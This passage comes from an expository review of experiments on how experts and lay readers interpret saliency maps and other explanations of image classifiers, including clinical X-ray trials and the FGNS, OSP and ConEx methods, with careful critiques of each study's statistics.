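The percentages apparently leave out neutral ratings, because the totals for correct classifications are slightly lower than 96 people would give. If so, participants accepted 23% of the errors on familiar digits and 57% of those on Kannada digits. The gap between acceptance rates for correct and wrong classifications was 77 percentage points for familiar digits and 33 for Kannada digits.

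People seem not to have noticed how much worse they were doing. They spent no longer on the Kannada errors than on errors in the familiar script, and found the examples about as helpful. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the scripts. Ford and Keane suggest that people who grew up with a script know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different digit, which a single typical example can't teach.

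The study shows the effect of familiarity but not of the explanations, because every group had explanations. The researchers matched the two sets of images for visual similarity, but some of the difference could still come from the script if Kannada numerals are harder to tell apart. The study had no participants who read Kannada, so it couldn't test whether the difference reverses for people who know that script and not the other.

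Expertise of this kind doesn't carry over to other subjects. Ford and Keane cite an experiment in which fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices at matching fingerprints, but no better with upside-down faces.

### Experts with a wrong adviser

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) compared experts with non-experts on the same images. The researchers tested 136 people on bird identification and sorted them into 83 experts, who scored 84% on average, and 53 non-experts, who scored 39%. Participants named the species in a photograph, then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation and could change their answer. The AI was right on six of the 12 photographs. The explanation was either a sentence describing the bird or three similar photographs, not a saliency map.

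When the AI's advice was wrong, experts kept their own correct answer significantly more often than non-experts did. With the AI's help, experts scored a few points above the AI's own accuracy of 50%, while non-experts scored slightly below it. Non-experts also depended more on the quality of the explanation. They identified 49.3% of the birds correctly when the three similar photographs showed the species the AI had named, but only 36.7% when at least two of the photographs showed other species.

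The experts were more likely to give up a correct answer when the similar photographs matched the AI's wrong prediction. If they had first named the right species and the AI then gave a wrong one, they kept their answer in 57% of cases when the photographs didn't match the AI's prediction, but in only 29% when all three did. In one mismatched case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers, so the explanation pointed an expert to the right answer.

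A convincing explanation of a wrong prediction thus led experts to abandon correct answers. Morrison and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind with the sentences, so the effect depends on the type of explanation. Saliency maps may have a different effect again, because a map for the wrong species can highlight the right part of the bird without showing the reader what that species looks like.

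### Trust in a plausible map

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) used hand-drawn maps as explanations and recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. For each image, participants saw a highlighted region and a faithfulness score, then rated whether they would recommend the model on a scale from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The researchers told them that every model was 97% accurate.

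The researchers invented the models, so they could pair any highlight with any score. The highlight was either on the part that distinguishes the classes or somewhere irrelevant, and the score was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. Participants had learned that the score is the share of slightly altered copies of the image on which the explanation gives about the same output as the model, so an explanation that scores 0.05 hardly describes the model.

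The students and doctors did three tasks. The first was telling male from female monarch butterflies. The students were taught that males have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins, and the doctors were taught nothing. The second was telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar butterfly, and both groups were taught the difference. The third was telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Neither group was taught anything for this task, so the doctors were the experts.

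The table shows how much mean trust changed in the first and third tasks. Asterisks mark the differences that Han and colleagues report as significant.

| Comparison | Butterflies, untaught doctors | Butterflies, taught students | X-rays, students | X-rays, doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned map instead of unaligned, high score | −0.10 | 1.50* | 0.23 | 1.81* |
| Aligned map instead of unaligned, low score | 0.25 | 1.05* | 0.00 | 1.11* |
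| High score instead of low, aligned map | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| High score instead of low, unaligned map | 0.80* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The effect of alignment is convincing because it depended on what people knew, not on their profession. Doctors ignored alignment when the images showed butterflies but responded strongly to it when they were X-rays, and students did the reverse. In the second task, where both groups knew the difference, alignment mattered to both. A short lesson about butterfly wings was enough to produce the effect.

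In the second row, aligned maps raised trust by more than a point among people who knew the subject. This is a problem because the position of a map that barely reflects the model gives no information about the model, so it shouldn't affect trust. One doctor wrote that the heatmap mattered more than any score.

Han and colleagues also conclude that lay readers base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Only one of the four effects of the faithfulness score on lay readers was significant, and it was for doctors in the butterfly task. In the X-ray task, where the students were the lay readers, the score changed the doctors' average trust slightly more than the students' (0.82 against 0.32 when the map was aligned). However, some students wrote that they relied on the score because they couldn't judge the highlighted region.

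The researchers reduced their already small samples by keeping only experts who classified all four images of a task correctly by themselves and only lay readers who got all four wrong. The published test statistics imply groups of roughly 20. That many lay readers is surprising, because someone guessing between two classes gets all four wrong only once in 16 times. Participants may therefore have been able to answer that they didn't know.

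The paper also misprints its threshold for significance. The researchers corrected for running 36 tests by dividing 0.05 by 36, which gives about 0.0014, but the paper prints 0.0001. The asterisks match 0.0014. At 0.0001, the lay readers' only significant effect (p = 0.00077) and both effects of alignment at a low score would no longer be significant, though the effects of alignment at a high score still would be.

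The lay readers were only partly right to focus on faithfulness, though Han and colleagues call that focus correct. A reader should check that a map is faithful before drawing conclusions from it, but a high faithfulness score alone is no reason to recommend a model. A faithful map may show that the model relies on snow to recognise wolves, and readers need domain knowledge to judge whether such a finding counts for or against the model.

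Real saliency maps seldom come with such a score, and their faithfulness is rarely as extreme as 0.05 or 0.95. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that earlier studies don't establish whether the degree of correctness affects how well people understand a model. It also cites work showing that people's intuitions influence what they take from an explanation, which makes images less suitable for testing the effect of correctness. A person who already knows that a pneumothorax shows up as a dark area may learn nothing from a map that marks that area, and still feel that the map has explained the model.

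### When the reader marks the wrong figure

*On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) tested seven saliency methods on a real model, the image-text model CLIP, where the target is a phrase instead of a class from a fixed list. Thirty-three participants looked at seven artworks, each with two phrases, such as "snake" or "Virgin Mary". They marked the regions they considered relevant to the phrase, then ranked the seven maps by how well each matched their marks. This is, in effect, the comparison that Yang and colleagues' theory describes.

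Participants ranked CLIP Surgery (a method designed for CLIP), LeGrad and Score-CAM above Grad-CAM and two of its relatives. Those with basic knowledge of art history preferred CLIP Surgery, while those with more knowledge slightly preferred LeGrad, but no difference by expertise was statistically significant. Because 62.5% of participants reported only basic knowledge, the more knowledgeable group had about a dozen people, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Many of the phrases also described things that take little expertise to find, such as a snake or a bridge.

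The participants' mistakes are more informative than comparing the groups. In Botticelli's *The Lamentation*, the dead Christ lies in the Virgin Mary's lap while two other women support his head and feet. Participants often marked these women as Mary too. In Petrus Christus's painting of a goldsmith's shop, they marked the belt around a woman's hips far more often than the red wedding girdle on the shop's ledge.

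Someone who marks the wrong woman as the Virgin will rank a map highly if it highlights the same woman, and rank it lower if it highlights only the Virgin. Alignment with a viewer's marks is therefore only as reliable as the viewer's knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' agreement about the maps was 0.71 for "snake" and 0.83 for the flowers in a Monet, but it was much lower for "lustful" and "Sphinx". Agreement among participants doesn't prove that a map is faithful either, because they compared the maps with their own marks and nobody tested the maps against the model.

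### What an expert can and can't check

A reader who knows the subject can check whether the highlighted region makes sense. Anyone might question a map of a wren that highlights a branch, but only someone who knows wrens would question one that leaves out the eyebrow. As with the octopus, a reader can't tell from an odd map whether the network or the method is at fault. The network may even have found a useful feature that birders have overlooked. One Merlin user whom Kim and colleagues interviewed hoped for this, but an expert who rejects every unfamiliar highlight would miss such a feature.

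When a saliency map looks right, an expert may be easier to mislead than a lay reader. A guided backpropagation map of a marsh wren would include the eyebrow even if the network's weights were random. A lay reader would see the outline of a bird, but a birder would see the correct field mark and might conclude that the network uses it to identify marsh wrens. Knowing more about wrens wouldn't expose this mistake. A test that could expose it is to cover the eyebrow and measure whether the network's score for "marsh wren" falls.

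## Do clinicians read the maps correctly?

Clinicians can often tell that a saliency map marks the wrong place, but there is little evidence that this protects them from wrong predictions. In a randomised trial with 457 hospital clinicians, heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from a biased model, even though they could highlight the bones when the question was about the lungs. Markings on an X-ray are more helpful when the AI is right, especially to doctors who are not radiologists.

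A trial can measure how accurate clinicians are when the AI is right, how accurate they are when it is wrong, and how much they say they trust the AI. These measures often lead to different conclusions, and many studies report only one of them.

### A pneumonia model that looked at bones

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians can catch a faulty model this way. The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia,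 heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

The clinicians first judged two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Clinicians saw either the predictions alone (231 people) or the predictions with heatmaps (226 people), assigned at random.

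The University of Michigan news article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The team had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. In the article's example, the heatmap marks the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

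The table adds the reported changes in accuracy to the baseline.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the standard model, clinicians who saw heatmaps gained 1.5 percentage points more than those who saw only predictions. The confidence intervals for the two gains overlap widely (2.0 to 6.9 points with heatmaps, 0.5 to 5.2 without), so this is weak evidence that the heatmaps helped.

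The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of them. The confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have lowered accuracy slightly further or restored nearly two thirds of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the trial rules out only full protection, not a useful partial effect. It also compares a reasonably accurate model with a biased one, which is not quite the same as comparing right predictions with wrong ones.

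The doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment trusted a model much less when the highlight was irrelevant, but Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians did not reject the biased model. Differences between the experiments may explain this. Han and colleagues asked doctors to judge the model, and kept only those who had classified every X-ray correctly by themselves. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had to diagnose a patient from many kinds of information, and were wrong about a quarter of the time without AI. Some may also not have known that a heatmap's colours mark the model's evidence, and so would have had no reason to take a highlighted spine as a warning. Sarah Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

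### The same X-ray with right and wrong advice

In a 2022 experiment, some physicians received correct advice about an X-ray and others received wrong advice about the same one. The participants were 220 US physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training (166 residents and 14 fellows), and the median time in practice was three years, so few of the radiologists had decades of experience.

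The physicians read eight chest X-rays with ChestAId, which they believed to be an AI tool with expert-level performance. The tool was a simulation, and radiologists had prepared its advice and explanations. For each physician, the advice was right in six cases and wrong in two, and its stated confidence was between 65% and 94%. Physicians opened each X-ray before they saw the advice and could return to the X-ray afterwards.

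One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition next to the patient's. A box shows where the evidence is, as a saliency map does, but radiologists had drawn these boxes by hand to resemble the output of a very good system.

| | Boxes | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
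| Accuracy, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Mean time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Mean time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians were significantly more accurate with boxes when the advice was right. When it was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses in both groups were wrong, and the small difference between them was not significant. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether boxes are better or worse than advice alone.

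The results for individual X-rays show how strongly the advice influenced the physicians. These are the figures for the group with boxes:

| What the X-ray showed | Wrong advice | Accuracy, right advice | Accuracy, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing abnormal | Pneumonia | 94% | 21% |
| Dislocated collarbone | Pleural plaque (thickened lung lining) | 100% | 13% |
| Hiatus hernia (stomach pushed into the chest) | Normal | 97% | 22% |
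| Right pneumothorax | Pneumonia | 97% | 27% |
| Pneumonia | Congested lung veins | 94% | 48% |
| Rib fracture | Lung nodule | 64% | 22% |
| Fluid in the lungs | Pneumonia | 99% | 17% |
| Left pneumothorax | Pneumonia | 96% | 21% |

Each figure in the last column is based on only 19 to 28 readings, but the pattern is the same for all eight X-rays. Since the advice was assigned at random, it must have caused most of the difference. The physicians did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so we don't know how many would have been right without it.

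The researchers also measured what they call simple trust, which is roughly how far a physician's diagnosis agrees with the advice, divided by the time spent on it. It was higher with boxes, even when the advice was wrong, so they warn that boxes may increase reliance on wrong advice. But the measure mixes agreement with speed. If two physicians accept the same wrong diagnosis, one after 10 seconds and the other after 20, the first has twice the simple trust. Looking at a box may take less time than comparing two X-rays, which alone would raise simple trust.

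Expertise and the stated confidence also mattered, but their effects are hard to interpret. When the advice was right, physicians who weren't radiologists did better with boxes than with typical X-rays only if the stated confidence was at least 80%, while radiologists did so only if it was below 80%. The researchers suggest that confident boxes especially swayed the non-radiologists, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of typical X-rays shown with low confidence. However, the boxes were also tighter, and the typical X-rays more typical, when the confidence was high, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stated confidence from that of the images.

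### What clinicians say and what they do

The ChestAId physicians also rated how useful the advice was, on a scale from −4 to 4. Radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than incorrect advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.39 points higher. The radiologists evidently noticed more of the errors in the advice. It is unclear whether they also rejected incorrect advice more often, because the accuracy figures for incorrect advice combine both groups.

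The type of explanation had no significant effect on these ratings or on the physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, even though boxes changed how accurate and how fast the physicians were. Asking them which explanation was more useful would not have revealed this difference in performance.

An experiment with intensive-care doctors supports the same conclusion. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors chose doses of fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), sometimes with an AI recommendation and sometimes with an explanation as well. The doctors' reports of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI. These explanations listed the importance of items in the patient's record, so they weren't saliency maps.

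### Who gains from correct advice?

Radiologists have less to gain from a marked X-ray than other doctors because they already know where to look. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave both groups advice that was always correct. According to Morton's news report on the study, *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, internal and emergency medicine physicians became significantly more accurate when the AI marked its findings on the X-ray. Radiologists improved slightly, but not significantly.

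The radiologists did become more confident in their diagnoses. The added confidence was harmless here because the advice was correct. It could be dangerous with wrong advice, which Gaube and colleagues did not test. Their result shows that markings can make up for some missing skill in reading X-rays, but not that less skilled readers can safely depend on them.

Two recent studies compared clinicians at different levels of expertise, though neither is a clean test of saliency maps. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) gave radiographers and students both correct and incorrect AI feedback. Radiographers were more accurate than students in every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers grouped all radiographers together regardless of experience, and they note that newly qualified radiographers may perform much like final-year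 students. Participants also used their own devices and could not go back to an earlier image during an examination, which may have lowered everyone's accuracy.

In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether patients' disease would be controlled. Each judged ten cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction and an explanation based on Shapley values. The specialists' sensitivity, the share of patients with controlled disease whom they identified, rose from 0.68 to 0.83, and the other doctors' rose from 0.77 to 0.90. But doctors can raise their sensitivity by answering "yes" more often, and specificity fell slightly. Accuracy across all 20 doctors rose from 57% to 65%. The model used clinical data instead of images, and the doctors always saw the prediction with the explanation.

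Neither study included lay people. No known trial from 2025 or 2026 showed the same saliency maps to specialists, trainees and lay readers, so we can't say how much each stage of medical training helps people read them.

### How much of the gain comes from the map?

If clinicians first work alone and then with both a prediction and a map, any improvement may come from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment that separated the two effects. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Their accuracy rose significantly with the prediction, from 82.5% to 87.7%, but the further rise to 88.5% with the map was not significant. Because the map always came last, that further rise might be due to practice.

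The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. Many reported benefits of medical saliency maps therefore come from studies whose designs can't support them.

Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) report a larger benefit for lung scans in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists classified 912 images as cancer or no cancer, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Reading time fell by about 25%, and accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, which means each radiologist went from about 30 errors to about one.

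Everyone did the two readings in the same order. The paper describes no break between them and no control group that read the images twice without maps. A second look at the same images could by itself make a radiologist faster and more accurate. The images were also not independent. The radiologists apparently read the model's test set, which contained 912 images, 38 from each of 24 patients. All the images from a patient with cancer seem to have counted as cancer, so recognising one patient could have helped with 38 answers.

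Nady and colleagues don't specify whether the second reading also showed the model's prediction. Even without a label, a bright spot on a nodule may reveal that the model predicted cancer. In the published test results, the model missed seven cancers and raised no false alarms, an accuracy of 99.2%. A radiologist who copied the model would have cut 30 errors to seven without learning anything from the location of the highlights. Because the model made so few errors, the study also provides almost no evidence on whether Grad-CAM leads radiologists to accept them.

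### Radiologists who rejected the maps

Experts don't always accept what a map shows. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that detects distal myopathy, a group of genetic muscle diseases, on MRI scans. Seven radiologists, mostly residents or clinical researchers, with one to nine years of experience, marked the diseased muscle on five images and then judged the network's maps of the same images.

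None of the seven agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. They complained of highlights outside the muscles and called some maps "very broad and generic". Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

The measurements support their criticism of the maps. On average, only 30% of a map's total value lay inside the outlines a senior radiologist drew. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues also ran a version of the deletion test that blurs either the most or the least important pixels first. Across the dataset, the two orders differed by an average of 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the maps showed very little of what the network relied on.

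Their distrust of the model is harder to justify, because the network classified 94.8% of the images correctly in cross-validation, where each image is tested by a network that wasn't trained on it. Experts who judge a model by how good its maps look can reject useful predictions or accept wrong ones. But the radiologists in this study made no diagnoses with the model's help, so we don't know whether they would have ignored its predictions in practice.

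The radiologists also disagreed about where the disease was. For one image, 80% of the map's value lay inside the senior radiologist's outline, but the share inside the seven participants' outlines ranged from 0% to 84%. Experts could therefore disagree about whether the same map was accurate.

### Why correct predictions aren't enough

*PulmoX-Net* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports much better ratings. In a clinician review, 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps from a chest X-ray model received a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, and the highlights matched the expected abnormality completely or partly in 95% of cases. However, all the reviewed predictions were correct, so the review doesn't show how often maps of wrong predictions look plausible. We would need to know that to tell whether a plausible map is a sign that the model is right.

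The model was right on about 89% of its test images. Suppose that 95% of its correct predictions have plausible maps. The value of looking at the map then depends on the share of wrong predictions that also have one:

| Wrong predictions with a plausible map | Chance that the model is right, plausible map | Chance that the model is right, implausible map |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89% | 89% |
| 60% | 93% | 50% |
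| 20% | 97% | 34% |

In the first row, the map gives the clinician no information. In the second, a plausible map adds little reassurance, but an implausible one is a serious warning. Wu and colleagues' review fits all three rows equally well. Chapagai and colleagues found that, in two of their three settings with a convolutional network, how strongly a map concentrated on the chest barely separated right findings from wrong ones. That suggests something close to the first row, although their measure was much coarser than a clinician's judgement.

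The review found signs that artefacts had influenced 9 of the 100 maps, even though every prediction was correct. A clinician who took such a map as proof of an error would therefore have rejected nine correct predictions.

### A plausible map of a wrong diagnosis

As with birds, knowing the subject helps most when the model has relied on something irrelevant, such as bone density, provided the clinician understands the map and acts on it. That knowledge can mislead the clinician when the map highlights a real abnormality but the model's diagnosis is wrong.

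Suppose a map marks a cloudy patch in the upper right lung and the model predicts pneumonia, but the patch is a tumour. A radiologist who sees that the patch matters may count the map as support for the model, although the map would look just as sensible if the model had predicted a tumour.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compares textual and visual explanations in clinical decision support. It reports that correct explanations misled users into agreeing with the AI when its advice was wrong, and that explanations with many inaccuracies lowered users' performance when the advice was right. Explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the advice. Clinicians can't count on that match, because a model may locate an abnormality correctly and still misidentify it.

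A radiologist who knows how a tumour differs from pneumonia could catch the mistake. The two differ in the shape of their edges, how they change over time and the patient's other symptoms, and the radiologist has to look for those differences in the X-ray and the patient's history.

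## Can a different presentation make up for missing knowledge?

A different presentation can make up for a little of what a lay reader doesn't know. In a 2025 experiment, people judged how a network had classified characters from an unfamiliar script. They were right 70% of the time when they saw typical examples of the predicted class, and 65% of the time when they saw the examples most similar to the image. Other remedies help people recognise which object a map is for, or what a highlighted region contains, but someone can recognise both and still miss a wrong prediction.

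### Typical examples instead of similar ones

In Ford and Keane's 2022 experiment, people accepted most of the errors on Kannada digits, and the similar training images shown with each one may have contributed. If a system searches for similar images within the predicted class and the prediction is wrong, it finds the images in the wrong class that look most like the misclassified digit, and these make the error look reasonable.

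Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, choose examples that are typical of the predicted class instead. Their method, FGNS, works as follows:

1. Use LIME to find the most important patches in 1,000 training images of each class, and keep the patches that recur.
2. Neutralise each patch in turn and measure how much the network's confidence changes across the class. Drop the unimportant and redundant patches, which leaves at most seven.
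3. Make a prototype of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over all its training images.
4. For each training image in the predicted class, add up the squared differences from the prototype inside the important patches. Show the three images with the smallest totals.

For example, suppose two patches matter for a digit, one where it has a loop and one where other digits have a tail. The prototype has a value of 1 for the loop and 0 for the tail. The network wrongly assigns this class to an image with values 0.4 and 0.6. One training image has values 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 1 and 0.1. A search for similar images would show the first, because it is much closer to the misclassified image (a squared distance of 0.02 against 0.61). FGNS would show the second, because it is much closer to the prototype (0.01 against 0.5). A reader who sees the clear loop and almost no tail in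 the second image can notice that the misclassified image looks different.

The formula in step 4 doesn't include the image on the screen, so every image with the same predicted class gets the same three examples unless the system first narrows the candidates to that image's neighbours. The examples show what the class looks like, but not why the network predicted it. The saliency method only helps to select the examples, and readers never see a map.

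Ford and Keane tested FGNS with 98 native English speakers. Each judged 36 classifications of six digits that the network often confused, and half of the classifications were wrong. One group saw the most similar images from the predicted class, and the other saw the examples chosen by FGNS.

| | Similar examples | FGNS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of errors, from 1 to 5 (higher means more correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
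| Mean rating of correct classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Classifications judged rightly | 65% | 70% |
| Classifications judged wrongly | 21% | 17% |
| Mean time per classification | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The remaining answers were presumably neutral. The gain is small, about two more right judgments per 36 classifications, but it came from people doubting errors more without doubting correct classifications more. In contrast, Grad-CAM had made Nguyen and colleagues' participants slightly more willing to accept both correct and incorrect classifications.

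Familiarity with a script makes a bigger difference than FGNS. In the 2022 experiment, people's mean rating of errors was a point lower for familiar digits than for Kannada digits, while FGNS lowered it by about a third of a point. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different images.

The 2025 experiment also can't show whether the elaborate selection of patches is necessary, because images chosen only for being close to the prototype might have worked as well. Ford and Keane acknowledge that the method may be less effective on natural images. The digits are clean and centred, so their median still looks like a digit, whereas the median of many photographs of a wren in different poses would be a blur.

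An error can also be explained with a counterfactual, a changed version of the image that the model would classify differently. Algorithms usually look for the smallest change that alters the prediction. Ford and Keane cite a study in which people who had to explain misclassifications often made larger changes, which brought the image closer to the class prototype. This may be why typical examples help. A tiny change that alters the prediction shows where the network puts the boundary between two classes, but a novice doesn't know where the boundary should be.

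### Removing what two classes share

A map is hard to read if it would look much the same for another class. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models such as CLIP, where the target is a phrase. For example, a map for "sheep" may highlight the horse and the dog in a photograph that contains no sheep.

CLIP turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, and compares it with the image's features. Phrases with related meanings have similar vectors. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 0) and the one for "sheep" is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity, which measures how close their directions are, is 0.6. If the part of the photograph showing the dog has the features (1, 0), it gets a value of 1 in the map for "dog" and 0.6 in the map for "sheep". After each map is rescaled, the dog is equally red in both.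 The average similarity between the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is 0.59, so such overlap is normal.

Orthogonal semantic projection (OSP) removes from the target phrase's vector whatever it shares with a list of other phrases. CASE similarly removes the rivals' gradients, but OSP changes the phrase's vector before the map is made. Removing "dog" from "sheep" leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after scaling to length 1. The dog now gets a value of 0 in the map for "sheep". If we instead remove "sheep" from "dog", the dog still gets 0.8 in the map for "dog".

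Bilgiç and colleagues call the unwanted highlights hallucinations, but in the example the dog does raise the model's score for "sheep", so the original map is faithful to that score. The corrected map instead shows what is specific to sheep, which is often more useful. The overlap between phrases also explains only part of the problem. Across five methods, the correlation between the similarity of two phrases and the strength of the misplaced highlights was between 0.18 and 0.35, which is weak support for calling the overlap a primary cause.

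To test OSP on people, the researchers chose 50 photographs of everyday scenes, each with at least two different objects. They used five methods, with and without OSP, to make maps for two objects in each photograph and one that was absent. The 200 participants didn't know which phrase a map was for. They chose between the two objects in the photograph and "none of them", and rated their confidence. After learning the answer, they rated how well the map had worked.

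OSP significantly improved participants' accuracy, and the improvement held across different levels of AI expertise. Based on the published test statistics, OSP accounted for about 7% of the variation in accuracy after setting aside the effect of the method. The choice of method mattered more, accounting for about 15% by the same measure.

The test gave OSP an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use, because its list of phrases contained only the two objects in the photograph and the absent one, which participants had to tell apart. Automatic tests used more general lists, such as 40 phrases per class written by a language model, and measured how well the maps separated the object from everything else, including every pixel of a map for an absent object. The average AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.76, so OSP doesn't depend on knowing what is in the picture. However, people never used the maps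 made with these lists.

The participants' task was also easier than judging a prediction, because they only had to recognise a horse or a dog, as in Selvaraju and colleagues' test of Grad-CAM. If OSP removed "house wren" from "marsh wren", the map might move to the marsh wren's white eyebrow. A novice would then know where to look, but would still need a picture of each species to know how each bird's eyebrow should look. Typical examples could supply those pictures, although neither study combined them with such maps.

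### Naming the highlighted region

A birder who saw a heatmap of Merlin's identification asked why the highlighted region was important. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tries to answer this by attaching names such as "yellow beak" to regions. The method first prompts the language model GPT-4o for visual attributes of each class. A segmentation program then outlines each attribute in photographs of that class. The method discards attributes that appear in fewer than 15% of the photographs or cover too little of the object.

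To find how the network represents each attribute, ConEx next averages the network's activations over 100 outlined examples and subtracts the average for 100 examples of other attributes. It uses the difference to locate the attribute in a new image and combines the result with an LRP map for the class. Finally, it weights each attribute by the fraction of the class's probability lost when it hides the attribute's region. If the model gives "hornbill" 80%, and hiding the yellow beak lowers this to 20%, the beak gets a weight of 0.75. An attribute whose removal lowers the probability only to 72% gets 0.1.

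The resulting maps did well on tests of faithfulness. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.1 on Insertion and 8.5 on Deletion, compared with 54.8 and 12.7 for Grad-CAM. The regions evidently contain much of what the network uses, but these tests don't measure whether the names are accurate.

Suppose the network recognises hornbills by the curve of the beak. Hiding the "yellow beak" also hides the curve, so the probability falls and the attribute gets a high weight. The examples that ConEx subtracts may show wings or eyes, in which case the difference reflects the presence of a beak as well as its colour. A lay reader who sees "yellow beak" would naturally conclude that the colour matters. But the name comes from GPT-4o's description of hornbills and may not match what the network uses about the beak, so it doesn't reliably supply the knowledge that an ordinary map leaves out.

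ConEx also can't show a feature that isn't on its list. For ImageNet, 3,602 attributes passed the filters, and they covered 37% of the object on average. The filters favour attributes that lie on the object, so if a classifier recognises wolves by the snow, ConEx might map whatever small effect the ears and fur have. Excluding spurious correlations is a weakness for someone checking a model, although Elisha and colleagues present it as a strength, because ordinary saliency maps have helped lay readers find these faults.

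The first of two studies compared ConEx with ACE and MCD, two earlier methods that also find concepts automatically. In it, 58 people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and had to pick the matching concept from five in the same class, each illustrated by typical image segments. Participants chose correctly 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD. They also recognised more of ConEx's concepts (70.5%, against 49.5% for ACE and 62.3% for MCD) and described them more consistently.

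Random guessing would score 20% if everyone chose one candidate, but participants could choose up to three, so guessing could have scored as much as 60% if any match counted. The guessing rate affects how impressive 72.1% is, but not how the three methods rank, because all three were tested the same way. The study shows people can recognise ConEx's concepts more easily than those of the two older methods. It didn't include ordinary saliency maps, and participants didn't judge whether the model was right.

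In the second study, participants rated lists of attributes for ten classes on a scale of 1 to 10. The averages were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the list matched the class. GPT-4o had proposed the attributes for those classes, so a good match was likely regardless of what the network had learned.

### Several classes and the confidence on one screen

Software could also show maps for the top few classes, each labeled with its class name and probability. This would address Rudin's objection to showing a map for only one class, and it would show when the second class is almost as probable as the first.

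The experiments described earlier tested only parts of such a display. Kim and colleagues' four maps had no class names, Nguyen and colleagues had no group that worked without seeing the model's confidence, and in the ChestAId experiment the boxes changed along with the stated confidence. Alqaraawi and colleagues added class scores, but these made no significant difference.

Suppose a display gives "marsh wren" 55% and "house wren" 43%, with a contrastive map that marks the head. A birder would check the eyebrow stripe. A lay reader would learn that the two species scored close together and that the model's choice between them depended on the head, which is enough to know what to look up. If the display gave "marsh wren" 99% and the model was wrong, the lay reader would have no warning.

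### When the answer is already on the screen

Readers of a text often have all the knowledge they need, because the passage itself contains the answer. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested whether highlighted words help people check answers by BERT, a language model from 2018. Each of the 136 participants saw eight questions, each with a passage and an answer, and judged whether the answers were correct. Four of the answers were wrong.

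Some participants saw the 15 most important words according to integrated gradients or conservative LRP, a version of LRP adapted to transformers. Others saw the words that people had highlighted to explain their own answers, a passage with only the answer marked, or a passage with no highlights. Still others received explanations in words.

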